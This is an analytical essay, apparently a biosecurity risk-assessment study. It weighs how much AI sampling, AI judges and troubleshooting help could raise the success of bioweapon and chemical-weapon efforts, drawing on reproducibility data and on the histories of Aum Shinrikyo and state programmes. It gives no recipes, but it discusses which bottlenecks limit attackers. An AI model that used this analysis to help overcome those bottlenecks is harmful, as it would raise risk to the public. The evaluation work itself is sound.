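Selection accuracy depended heavily on how many of the sixteen solutions were correct:

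| Correct solutions among 16 | Weighted vote picks a correct one | Highest-scored solution is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Two | 13.5% | 26.6% |
| Three or more | 75.6% | 67.7% |

When only one of sixteen solutions is correct, a random pick would be right 6.25% of the time. The trained judge did a bit more than twice as well, and the vote did slightly worse than random because it favours frequent answers. Extra samples added so little because a problem that gets its first correct solution only after eight failures will usually end up with one or two, and selection is weakest when so few are correct.

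Yue and Qu then asked whether the reasoning behind the correct answers was sound. They gave 195 solutions with the right number to GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, without indicating that the answers were right. It classified the working as supported in 12 cases, refuted in 181 and uncertain in two. People agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, and another strong model gave the same verdict in 33 of 34 cases. Some of the refutations may be too harsh, because about 12% of them depended on features of the diagram that the written description did not fully specify. The 195 solutions were also specially chosen, so the 6% judged to be supported is not the rate for correct answers in general. It is still far below the 90% that Brown and colleagues found on grade-school arithmetic.

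### Whether more checking solves the problem

Drawing more samples from a model does not by itself show which ones are good. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a deliberately extreme case, in which a model picks at random among a hundred possible plans and exactly one plan is bad. Nearly every sample is good, but the samples look the same whichever plan is the bad one, so a person with no other information can draw thousands and still not know which plan to avoid. That person needs outside evidence, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows the subject.

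A judge that picks the better of two samples 55% of the time would need roughly 270 comparisons to reach 95% accuracy by majority vote, if its errors were independent. But real judges repeat their mistakes. Iyengar examined published verdicts from eight AI judges on a Llama model's answers to 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

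A single judge call, picked at random, accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted slightly more of both, at 95.5% and 53.4%. The share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On 646 graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 samples per question it raised the success rate by 4.8 points. The only way to find out which result would occur was to test the procedure on questions with known answers.

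(Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, summarise a checker by the difference between its two acceptance rates, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The single judge on the competition problems scores 0.42. In their theory, a lower score means a larger shortfall from the best achievable result.)

Iyengar mainly wanted to work out how to divide a fixed computing budget between drawing samples and checking them. The method estimates error rates from a small set of tasks with known answers and uses them to choose a division for new tasks. It came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. Checking as much as possible was never the best choice. When an AI agent had made only one attempt at fixing a software fault, filtering it through a checker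 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to use instead. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and some tests used simulated checkers. The method also assumes that samples for a given task are independent.

### Evidence that models can choose well

The results so far suggest that pass@k greatly exaggerates what a user can achieve. But stronger models may be able to rank samples, including their own, well enough to capture most of the gain. The best evidence for this comes from Sunkaraneni and colleagues, who took eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, at each of the 500 programming tasks from the earlier plateau example. AI critics first rejected attempts that looked wrong, and AI judges then compared the rest in pairs, without access to the hidden tests that decided the score.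 A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, and the chosen attempt solved 76.4%, close to the maximum of 79.0%.

The table compares this experiment with the earlier ones. The last column gives the share of the gap between the single-attempt rate and pass@k that selection closed.

| Task and number of samples | Single attempt | Chosen sample | At least one correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
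| Competition mathematics, 10,000 (Brown and colleagues) | 27% | 41% | 98% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics, 256 (Bay and Yearick) | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Hard geometry, 16 (Yue and Qu) | 24% | 38% | 69% | 31% |
| Software tasks, 8 (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67% | 76% | 79% | 78% |

These rows differ in task, model, number of samples and selection method, so the last row's result can't be attributed entirely to better judges. The software model was already right two times in three, and selection is much easier when correct samples are common. But Sunkaraneni and colleagues also did well on difficult mathematics problems with a lower starting point, where selection raised the success rate from 48.8% to 71.2%, against a maximum of 75.0%. On a set of hard formal proofs, selection raised the rate from 19.5% to 25.0%, against a maximum of 32.3%, and that gain could have been chance.

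Selection also worked better when the judges had more information. With a different model's attempts at the software tasks, selection closed only 24% of the gap. Giving the judges access to the surrounding code raised this to 40% for the same attempts, and their accuracy in single comparisons rose from about 54% to 59%. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also report cases in which a simple rule beat the AI judge, and others in which a poor judge made the result worse than no selection.

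If a company builds selection into its product, the user sees one answer, and the product's single-attempt rate already includes the benefit of selection. In the software experiment, the whole system's single-attempt rate is 76.4%, but an evaluator who tested only the underlying model would report 67.0%.

Even in the experiments with pessimistic results, selection raised the success rate by about half in geometry and by two thirds in Bay and Yearick's data. An increase that large could matter a good deal to someone with only one laboratory attempt.

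### From mathematics to laboratory protocols

The distinction between having a correct sample and knowing which one it is doesn't depend on the subject, so it also applies to laboratory protocols. The size of the gap between the two varied from task to task even within mathematics, so it can't be assumed to be the same for protocols. These experiments also don't show whether an AI model judges protocols better than a novice does.

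The geometry results indicate what would happen if selection were equally hard in biology or chemistry. In the earlier example of a model that is right 5% of the time, sixteen independent samples have a 56% chance of including at least one correct answer, but most often they include none or only one. At the selection rates in the geometry table, the person would end up with a correct answer about 7% of the time using the weighted vote and 12% using the highest-scored sample. Pass@16 would therefore overstate this person's chance of choosing correctly by a factor of four to eight, while the 5% figure would understate it by a factor of up to about two and a half. Because the example is invented and uses selection rates from geometry, it is not an estimate for biology or chemistry.

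Protocols could be harder to judge than mathematics answers for several reasons. Voting counts identical answers, and two long written procedures are rarely identical. Judges trained on labelled examples, like the one in the geometry study, need thousands of cases with known outcomes, which cost far more to collect in a laboratory than in geometry. A judge given only the text also lacks information about the equipment and materials, much as the judges of the software fixes did worse without the surrounding code.

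The audit by Yue and Qu raises another concern. A mathematics answer counts as correct if the final number is right, even if the steps are wrong, but someone following a protocol needs the steps to be right. Benchmarks that score only the final answer could therefore overstate how often a model's full instructions would succeed.

Other differences point the opposite way. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, while a laboratory task may have many workable procedures, so good samples could be more common. Some bad protocols may contain mistakes that any well-read reviewer would notice. Nearly all the models that wrote the samples in these experiments were small or old by late-2026 standards, so current models may be right more often and better at judging samples.

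The comparison with novices matters because novices often fail to spot wrong advice. If models are much better at spotting it, they could provide uplift by choosing among protocols as well as writing them, and a test that scores only the writing would miss this. But if models tend to approve the same plausible mistakes they make, asking one to check its own work would mainly make the user more confident.

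Researchers could measure this with harmless procedures by having novices and models choose from the same set of protocols, then testing which ones work. Testing would take laboratory attempts, usually several for each protocol, whereas mathematics answers can be checked against a key.

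## Ordinary research: how long failures take to explain, and what AI and automation change

Scientists doing legitimate work have training and good equipment, and they can openly ask for help when an experiment fails. If they still need months to find the cause, someone with less training who works in secret will probably not find it faster, although that person may settle for a cruder result. Few laboratories publish their failures, so the best figures come from projects in which scientists tried to repeat published work and recorded what went wrong.

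### Repeating published cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, led by the non-profit Center for Open Science and its partners, ran from 2013 to 2020. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 widely read papers and completed 50 of them. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) recorded the stages at which the others were dropped in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

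| Stage | Experiments remaining |
|---|---|
| Selected for repetition | 193 |
| Still in the project after contact with the original authors | 110 |
| Detailed plan submitted for peer review | 97 |
| Plan accepted | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

Of the 143 experiments that the team didn't complete, 117 never reached the laboratory. Incomplete written methods were a major reason. None of the 193 experiments had been published in enough detail for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors for more. About half needed only a few or some clarifications, but 20% needed what the team classed as strong or extreme ones. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for another 32% they were no help or didn't reply.

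Specialists, often including the original authors, had reviewed the plans for the 76 experiments that did start, and many of the original authors had shared materials. Even so, only 25 of the 76 ran without changes. For the other 51, the team made all the necessary changes in 21 cases, some of them in 18 and none in 12. The size of the change had almost no relation to whether the team could make it (the correlation was 0.01), so a problem that looked small at the start could still stop the work.

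The whole process took an average of 197 weeks per paper, or nearly four years. Peer review and writing took up much of that time, but the laboratory phase alone averaged 90 weeks, usually for two or three experiments. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment, more than three times the $15,000 available to the group in the reporting standard's worked example.

I would not carry those weeks and dollars over to a weapons assessment, and neither should a developer.

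The replicators had to produce a statistically convincing measurement, often with more animals than the original study, and had to follow a plan fixed in advance. Someone who only wants a procedure to work doesn't have to do either. The experiments also tested new findings rather than established techniques. The share of plans that needed changes is more informative, because it shows how often a careful plan doesn't work as written in a different laboratory.

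(A companion paper by Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, covers the 158 effects measured in the completed experiments. It asks whether the original findings hold up, which is a separate matter from whether a competent team can carry out the procedure.)

### One failure, several explanations

When a repeat failed, the team often could not tell why, because the possible causes look the same in the lab. Errington and colleagues list several: the original result may have been wrong, the team may have departed from the plan without noticing, the written method may have left out something important, or the result may have depended on a factor nobody had identified.

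In one experiment, a preliminary step kept falling short of the level the plan required. The team obtained fresh materials, tried changes that the original authors suggested, and made several more attempts. They eventually stopped because costs were rising and they could see no solution. Another experiment also failed early on, but the team learned from a pilot study how to adjust the plan, and they finished it. An outsider could not have told from the initial failures which of the two experiments was worth continuing.

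According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*, the team did not finish replicating 11 of the 29 papers that had accepted replication plans. For four of the 11, it started experiments but stopped without any result.

Peer reviewers readily offered explanations once they knew the results. In one study, they raised no concern about a substitution in the materials when they reviewed the plan. After the repeat gave a different result from the original, they cited that substitution as the reason. They may have been right. Thinking of the explanation presumably took them an afternoon at most, but only further laboratory experiments could have settled whether it was correct.

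Hines and colleagues described a similar case in 2014. Two highly skilled cancer laboratories got different results when measuring breast cells, and spent more than a year unable to find out why. Each could repeat its own results, so neither had particular reason to suspect its own work. The cause was a small difference in technique.

Random variation adds to the difficulty. Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips led a collaboration of three laboratories that measured the lifespans of 22 strains of small worms and tested ten chemicals that might extend them. In their 2017 results, the laboratories agreed closely with one another, but individual trials were much less repeatable, so most of the remaining variation did not come from one laboratory being better than another.

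In an invented example, a correct procedure visibly succeeds in 70% of runs and a slightly wrong one in 40%, and a researcher starts out thinking the two equally likely. A failed run is twice as likely with the wrong procedure (60% against 30%), so one failure raises the chance that the procedure is wrong from 50% to 67%. Three failures in a row raise it to 89%. If the researcher then abandons the procedure, there is still a one in nine chance that it was correct.

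The worm laboratories reached their agreement by putting a great deal of work into their written records. In a statement from the Buck Institute, where Lithgow worked, Driscoll credited "documenting in unprecedented detail everything we do in the lab". The field had needed this because, as Phillips told the University of Oregon, ageing research has a history of one laboratory finding a result that another can't reproduce. Lithgow told Cosmos, a science magazine, that such results had traumatised him.

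### Whether chemistry transfers better on paper

Chemists often have more confidence in their written procedures than biologists do. The journal *Organic Syntheses* offers an unusual test of that confidence, because it publishes a procedure only after an independent laboratory has repeated it. Each reaction must succeed at least twice in the laboratory of one of the journal's editors, according to the American Chemical Society's Division of Organic Chemistry.

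*Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) reports that the journal rejected 7.5% of submitted articles, or 1 in 13, between 2010 and 2016 because its editors could not come reasonably close to the reported results. Danheiser was the journal's editor in chief. *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013), a Depth-First blog post about another of his editorials, gives earlier rates of about 12% for 1982 to 2005 and 3–5% for the period the editorial treated as current.

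These failure rates are low compared with the cancer project, where two thirds of the experiments that started needed changes. But the rates count different things, and some of the differences make chemistry look more reliable. As Depth-First points out, the board approves an outline and then reviews the full procedure before anyone tries it, so the procedures that reach the laboratory are probably among the best in the field. The authors also know that someone will check their work. Checkers who run into trouble can consult them, and a procedure that fails at first but works after a conversation does not count as a rejection. The share that would fail on the first try without the authors' help must be higher, though nobody seems to have published it.

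Another difference is that a procedure can fail the journal's test by producing less of the substance than the authors claimed. Bergman and Danheiser write that chemists rarely fail completely to repeat a published result, but often have trouble matching the exact figures. The 7.5% may therefore overstate the problem for someone who needs only some of the product.

The level of detail in the instructions is the hardest difference to allow for. Organic Syntheses requires considerably more detail than other journals do, whereas the cancer papers were ordinary research articles. The worm collaboration suggests that biology experiments can also be reproduced well in other laboratories when people write down enough detail, so part of the gap between chemistry and biology may come from how detailed the instructions were.

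The figures give moderate support to the view that written chemical procedures transfer better, mainly because of the editors' broader judgement that outright failure is rare. They don't show that text alone is enough, or how a novice would do, because the editors who repeat the procedures are experienced chemists. Bergman and Danheiser stress that replication remains difficult even for skilled people. They also suggest that laboratories ask a colleague without experience in the area to repeat a new result from the written instructions, which implies that success isn't assured.

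Small failure rates also add up over a long procedure. If a typical article contained three reactions (an assumed number) and they failed independently, a 7.5% rejection rate would mean that each reaction failed about 2.6% of the time. An experienced chemist who ran ten such reactions in a row, without retries, would then get all ten to work 77% of the time.

### How models score on troubleshooting tests

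Several benchmarks measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment. ProtocolQA, one of the simpler ones, consists of questions about the failures that result when steps in published laboratory protocols are changed or omitted. The version described in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 multiple-choice questions.

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to practice because its questions are about problems that come up in laboratory work on viruses. Specialists averaged only 22.1% in the original study by Götting and colleagues (2025).

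Models have matched that baseline and in many cases passed it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the test's original paper as showing that models outperform human experts. The model in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* did no better than other open models, and sometimes worse, but it roughly matched the experts on this test and on a related one about human pathogens. Models far below the best, including some that anyone can download, can therefore answer such questions about as well as experts.

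The low expert score may mean that troubleshooting is so difficult that even specialists usually get it wrong, in which case a model that does better provides valuable help. It may also mean that a written question is a poor substitute for being in the laboratory, where an expert can look at the equipment, ask a colleague what happened yesterday and run a quick control. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

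The questions also differ from real failures in ways that make them easier. Every question has an answer its author knows, and in ProtocolQA the fault is always in the text. In the cancer project the fault could be in the text, the materials, the team's technique or the original finding, and sometimes nobody found it. The two laboratories in the breast-cell dispute could not have written a question about their problem until they had solved it.

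### From a good answer to a shorter delay

A correct diagnosis saves laboratory time only if the person acts on it, and they usually have to test it first. The time saved depends on how long each test takes and how many wrong explanations the person would otherwise have tested.

Suppose that a failure has eight equally plausible causes, that exactly one is right, and that each takes two weeks to test. Someone who tests them in random order needs 4.5 tests on average, or nine weeks. Now suppose that an adviser suggests one cause to test first and is right with probability q. If the suggestion is wrong, the person tests the other seven in random order, which brings the average total to five tests. The expected number is

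$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times 5 = 5-4q$$

| Chance that the first suggestion is right | Average number of tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (a random guess) | 4.5 | 9 weeks |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6 weeks |
| 90% | 1.4 | 2.8 weeks |
| 100% | 1.0 | 2 weeks |

An adviser who is right half the time, four times as often as chance, cuts the delay by a third. A perfect adviser cuts it by more than three quarters but can't bring it below the two weeks a single test takes. These savings are large enough to matter to someone who can make only a few attempts, but they are much smaller than the difference in speed between getting an answer from a model and getting a result from a laboratory.

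The example optimistically assumes that the right cause is on the list, that each test gives a clear result, and that only one thing went wrong. If the right cause is not on the list, as in the breast-cell dispute, the person spends sixteen weeks testing all eight and learns only that the cause is something else. The step-by-step retry model also suggests that novices often have several faults at once.

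A model can also write plausible explanations as easily as it writes protocols, so the user again has to choose among samples. Ten reasonable-sounding explanations are of limited use to someone who can test only two. Even the cancer project's reviewers, who were specialists, had this difficulty.

AI might help more before the first attempt than after a failure. The cancer team filled some gaps in the published methods with their own laboratories' standard practice, and a model trained on the relevant literature could presumably make similar guesses. If the guesses are good, fewer attempts fail and need explaining. Troubleshooting scores measure neither this benefit nor time saved. Measuring time saved would require giving people real failures from harmless experiments, with and without a model, and counting the attempts they need to get a working result. The novice trial comes closer to such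 a test than any benchmark does.

### A model and a laboratory robot

In one ABC-Bench task, a model has to write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot (a machine that moves small measured amounts of liquid) carry out a routine procedure for joining pieces of DNA. A computer then checks the program in simulation and gives partial credit for each requirement it meets.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times each. The models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in every run. Nine human experts, given up to five hours for the task, averaged 0.20. They had doctorates or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python.

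That gap probably reflects programming skill as much as knowledge of biology. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that code can largely solve their tasks, that some experts made programming errors, and that people might have divided their time better if they had known how they were doing. A biologist who struggles to program the robot may still be able to do the procedure by hand. Two models already have full marks, so the task also can't measure further improvement.

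The researchers then tried the procedure on a real robot with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A person gave the model a commercial kit's instructions, photographs of the robot's work surface and the locations of the materials. The model wrote a program, and the person tried to run it. When the software rejected the program, the person passed the error message back and the model corrected it, usually in one round. In all three experiments the robot then ran the finished program without a fault, and DNA sequencing confirmed the intended product.

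Three successes in three attempts is encouraging, but a method that worked only 37% of the time would still do that well in one case out of twenty. The procedure was also standard and used a kit designed to make it reliable, and people did the work before and after the robot's part. The experiment showed that the method works, but not whether it saves time or money, because it did not include a comparison with doing the same work by hand.

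It also contains no laboratory failure to explain. Every error the model corrected came from software, which reported it immediately, before anyone had used any materials. The researchers found that the model did better with the real robot than in simulation. They suspect this is because the model didn't always check its own work in the simulator, while the person with the robot kept going until the program ran.

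That difference affects how to count attempts. Suppose each try at writing a program has an independent 40% chance of producing one that fails to run. Five tries give a 99% chance of at least one that runs, and because it is immediately clear which one runs, the best-of-many rate is the right one to use. But a program that runs can still give the wrong result in the laboratory, and extra tries at the software stage do not reveal this. If a running program produces the right result half the time, the chance of success after one bench attempt is still about 50%. A robot can move some of the errors from the bench to the computer, where retrying takes almost no effort, and the attempt budget then applies only to the errors that remain.

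## Histories of weapons programmes: time, money, attempts and harm to the makers

The scientists who repeated the cancer experiments worked openly and could stop when costs rose too far, whereas people who try to make biological or chemical weapons have to hide, and an arrest or an accident can end their work. The histories of these people are the only direct evidence of how many tries they get, but very few such histories exist. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread airborne biological weapons. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons harmed nobody. The other was the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States, which killed five people.

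### Aum Shinrikyo's attempts

Aum is by far the better documented of the two, mostly because of *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, meeting some of them in a Tokyo prison. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study, so his review is not an independent check on it.

The cult began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, with offices in three other countries. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the biological part of its weapons programme took six years and cost about $10 million. That cost is more than 600 times the $15,000 available to the small group in the reporting standard's worked example. About a dozen members of the cult's inner circle carried out the attacks.

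The table lists the known releases, combining accounts by Bleek and by Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

| Date | Release | Deaths | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A toxin, near six sites including an airport and the parliament | None | Some exposed themselves, no illness |
| 1993 | A second biological agent, from a roof and later from a truck | None | Several inhaled it, no illness |
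| 1993 | The toxin again, against individuals and a subway station | None | None reported |
| March 1994 | Sarin, a nerve agent, against a rival religious leader | None | Contaminated the operators |
| June 1994 | Sarin, in the town of Matsumoto | Seven | None reported |
| March 1995 | Sarin, in the Tokyo subway | Thirteen | None reported |

(Counts differ slightly between accounts. Fox News, reporting on the study's launch, gives eight deaths at Matsumoto.)

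All three of the cult's biological rounds failed, but its chemical record was mixed. Two of the three sarin releases killed people. The cult also made small quantities of other chemical agents and tried to assassinate people with some of them, but according to Bleek those attempts never worked.

These rows list attacks, each of which followed an unknown number of laboratory attempts. The relevant attempt budget for a risk assessment is the number of those laboratory attempts, and nobody seems to have counted them for Aum.

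### What the group learned from failing

Aum had plenty of evidence that its biological products did nothing. It tested the toxin, saw no effect, and released it anyway. In the terms used earlier, the group had a checker but ignored the result. One member fell into a tank of the material and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. Several others breathed in the second agent without harm.

The explanation may be that the people in charge received false reports. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the launch of the Danzig study, leaders often exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's head, Shoko Asahara. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book describes the same habit in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, where staff who feared punishment reported false results. In these programmes, whoever decided on the next attempt often didn't know how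 the last one had gone, as the models of repeated attempts all assume they do.

It was also much easier to know that something had failed than to know why. Bleek describes the causes as still somewhat ambiguous two decades later, even after interviews with the people involved. He considers one explanation the most plausible for each agent, but he also thinks there were more causes than were needed to produce the failure. If the group had overcome the first obstacle, it would still have faced several others. A group in that position can fix a real fault and see no improvement, as in the invented five-step procedure.

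Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. He was wrong about the trick, but it was reasonable enough to take the cult's repeated failures as evidence that its plan couldn't work. The cult came to rely on chemical weapons instead.

Before that it had switched from one biological agent to another and then back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that skill with one agent is of little use with the next, so a group that switches starts learning from scratch. If she is right, an actor that has failed has to choose between keeping a plan that may be hopeless and switching, which escapes the old plan's problems but gives up most of what practice has taught. None of the simple formulas includes this trade-off.

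### Why the chemical effort killed and the biological one did not

Aum ran its biological and chemical weapons programmes under one leader, with the same money and need for secrecy, over much the same years. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of terrorism offers, and it weakens one explanation.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, suggests that cults may be the organisations least suited to such work, because a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere harms scientific judgement. That is very likely true, but the same cult, with the same atmosphere, made sarin, so organisation alone can't explain the difference between its biological and chemical efforts. It could explain part of the difference if bad management does more damage in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it does, because a biological programme depends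 most on people passing skills to one another, which secrecy and fear hinder.

Danzig's own explanation is about skill. The head of the biological work had trained as a virologist, but both of the agents he worked on came from bacteria. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". This explanation combines two claims, that Aum had the wrong biologist and that biology demands more tacit knowledge than chemistry, whoever is doing it. If only the first is true, a better-staffed cult would have succeeded, but if the second is true as well, it might still have struggled. With only one biological team and one chemical team to compare, we can't tell from the Aum record which is the case.

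The FBI concluded that one man, a government scientist who worked on biological weapons, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. So a highly skilled person could kill people with a biological agent without a cult or any other team, which is some evidence against the view that such weapons always need a group with many specialities. But he had expert training, years of practice and access to a proper laboratory all at once, so his case doesn't show which of them mattered most.

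The clarity of the feedback may also have mattered. As described above, the biologists had fairly clear signs that they had failed, but they didn't know why. On the chemical side, the first sarin release missed its target and contaminated the people operating it. If they fell ill, which is likely with a nerve agent, the group learned immediately that the product was dangerous and that the problem lay in how they had used it. About three months later, sarin killed people in Matsumoto. This fits the idea that a failure is more useful when it points to the faulty step. But one sequence of events is weak evidence, and the chemists' better training would have produced much the same sequence.

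The Islamic State's chemical weapons of 2015 to 2017 are also a reason for caution. They were crude, even though the group had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. In both the historical evidence and the research on repeated experiments, chemistry transferred better on paper than biology, but its procedures still could not be relied on to work.

Danzig and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from their comparison, quoted by Fox News, that conventional bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. The ordering seems right. The estimate for biologists is hard to reconcile with Aum itself, which had no working biological weapon after more than three years, and presumably describes people who already know what they are doing.

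### State programmes

Governments have had far more money, time and talent. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book compares what several of them got for it.

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion (estimate) | Working weapons, but the newer kind it pursued in its last two decades stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
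| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo (biological) | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The Soviet programme employed thousands of people and the Iraqi programme about a hundred. Programmes that spent more got better results, but every programme got a poor return on its money.

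With a colleague, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. The Americans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the agents they were working on, even though their programme recruited from the country's best universities. She reports that at Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, leading virologists hired from the nearby university spent their first five years experimenting and learning, even though specialists from another Soviet weapons site came to train them.

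It therefore took five years to pass a working skill from one Soviet site to another with expert pupils, ample funds and teachers present. She believes it would have taken much longer without the teachers, which is plausible because written instructions alone would have conveyed less. But Vector had the teachers, so we can't tell from its history how much longer it would have taken without them.

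The five years at Vector and the two decades in the United States are how long states took to reach a military standard, not how long a terrorist would need. States wanted several kinds of weapons that armies could store, transport and rely on. Someone who would settle for a crude weapon used once could stop much earlier.

The interviews also suggest that experts can underestimate how hard a weapon is to make until they go through the work step by step. Soon after the anthrax letters, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he said that it was easy. She then asked him to describe each stage of the work. At every stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and in the end he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists did the same.

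She takes this as a sign that first impressions exaggerate the threat, and she may be right. But the exercise would likely produce the same result even if first impressions were accurate. Listing every stage of a task brings to mind the obstacles but not the ways around them, and almost any project sounds unlikely to succeed when described as a series of steps that must all go right. Specialists supply many of the numbers in current risk models, and their estimates may depend quite heavily on whether they were asked about the whole task or its parts.

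Secrecy slowed covert programmes. Managers kept people apart so that nobody knew too much, which meant that scientists with a problem could not find the colleague who had already solved it. Managers also promoted people for loyalty over competence, and at one point a dentist ran one of the South African facilities.

The interviewer from Hear This Idea suggested that if these programmes failed because bad managers ran them, the next one might have a good manager. Bleek has a similar worry, and writes that Aum's struggles owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that secrecy causes the bad management, because a manager who needs absolute loyalty, however talented, has fewer competent people to choose from. This is a good answer for large programmes. It is weaker for two or three friends who already trust one another, although they would lack a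 large programme's range of skills.

### The case for a larger attempt budget

The histories so far seem to support single-attempt scoring, because failure was common and people learned little from each failure. But Aum's record can also reasonably be read as evidence against it.

Aum tried to spread biological agents in 1990, and two more attempts failed in 1993. It also failed with sarin in March 1994, but later carried out two deadly attacks. Danzig said at the launch that it was "striking that they kept coming back to this", and his report treats persistence as one of the main reasons for the cult's success. An assessor in 1993 who allowed Aum only one or two attempts, and concluded from the results that it was harmless, would have been badly wrong.

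Nobody stopped the cult, either. The study describes Japanese law enforcement as "remarkably lax". When the cult released its second agent from a roof in a residential neighbourhood, neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

The table above shows five rounds of attacks before the one in the subway, and none of the five ended the effort. If each round had carried a 50% risk of ending it, the chance of the effort continuing through all five would have been about 3%. At a 30% risk the chance would have been 17%, and at 10% it would have been 59%. The record therefore fits a low stopping risk per round much better than a high one, and when that risk is low, the attempt budget matters a great deal.

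The first good reply to this is that Aum is famous because it lasted long enough to kill people. Groups that the police caught at the first try, or that poisoned themselves, left less behind to study. Estimating the stopping risk from Aum will therefore give a number that is too low.

The second reply is that the cult's failures protected it. Members who breathed in the biological material were unhurt because it was harmless. Bleek thinks that, had the group made a working product, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves while producing and spreading it. The stopping risk would then have risen along with the chance of success, so a more competent group might have had fewer attempts than Aum did. The simple formula and the calculation above miss this because they assume a constant risk per attempt.

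Third, the police interrupted the work without ending it. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and it did not resume the biological work until 1992. According to the CNAS study, such scares made the cult shelve its programmes several times: "trial and error entail risk and, in this case, provoked disruption". An interruption can therefore set an actor back a year or two and force it to rebuild, even if it does not end the effort.

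These replies weaken the argument for a low stopping risk, but not the main point, which is that a rich and committed group made at least six rounds of attacks over five years, and an unknown but surely much larger number of laboratory tries. A pass@1 figure is the wrong summary for an actor like that. We can learn little from the Aum record about the group with $15,000, because that group lacks most of what gave the cult its many tries (the money, the land and the dozens of helpers).

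CNAS (2011) quotes the study's best-known image, in the version picked out by the columnist David Ignatius. It compares dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, where many pulls of the trigger do no harm but some of the chambers hold a bullet. This is similar to the earlier example, in which most actors have a hopeless plan and a few have a workable one. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of plan apart until one succeeds, and often the actors can't either.

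### Whether AI can convey tacit knowledge

According to all of these histories, a lack of tacit knowledge was a major cause of the failures. If a language model could supply that knowledge, the histories would be much less useful for predicting how future programmes will go.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that AI models can pass on what people call tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, sets out their reasoning. They say that this knowledge is a bundle of separate capabilities, each of which can be put into words and then passed on by a model. They therefore want assessors to stop presuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They report that the leading models of late 2024 could already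 give meaningful help, and that developers who relied on the tacit-knowledge barrier underestimated the risk.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training and worked alone from what he found online. His notes record choices between alternatives, practical obstacles and repeated troubleshooting, so he did much more than follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey claim that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

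The case seriously weakens the simplest version of the tacit-knowledge argument, that an untrained person with only written information will get stuck. Breivik didn't get stuck, even without a language model. Someone with a patient adviser at any hour should find such work easier than he did.

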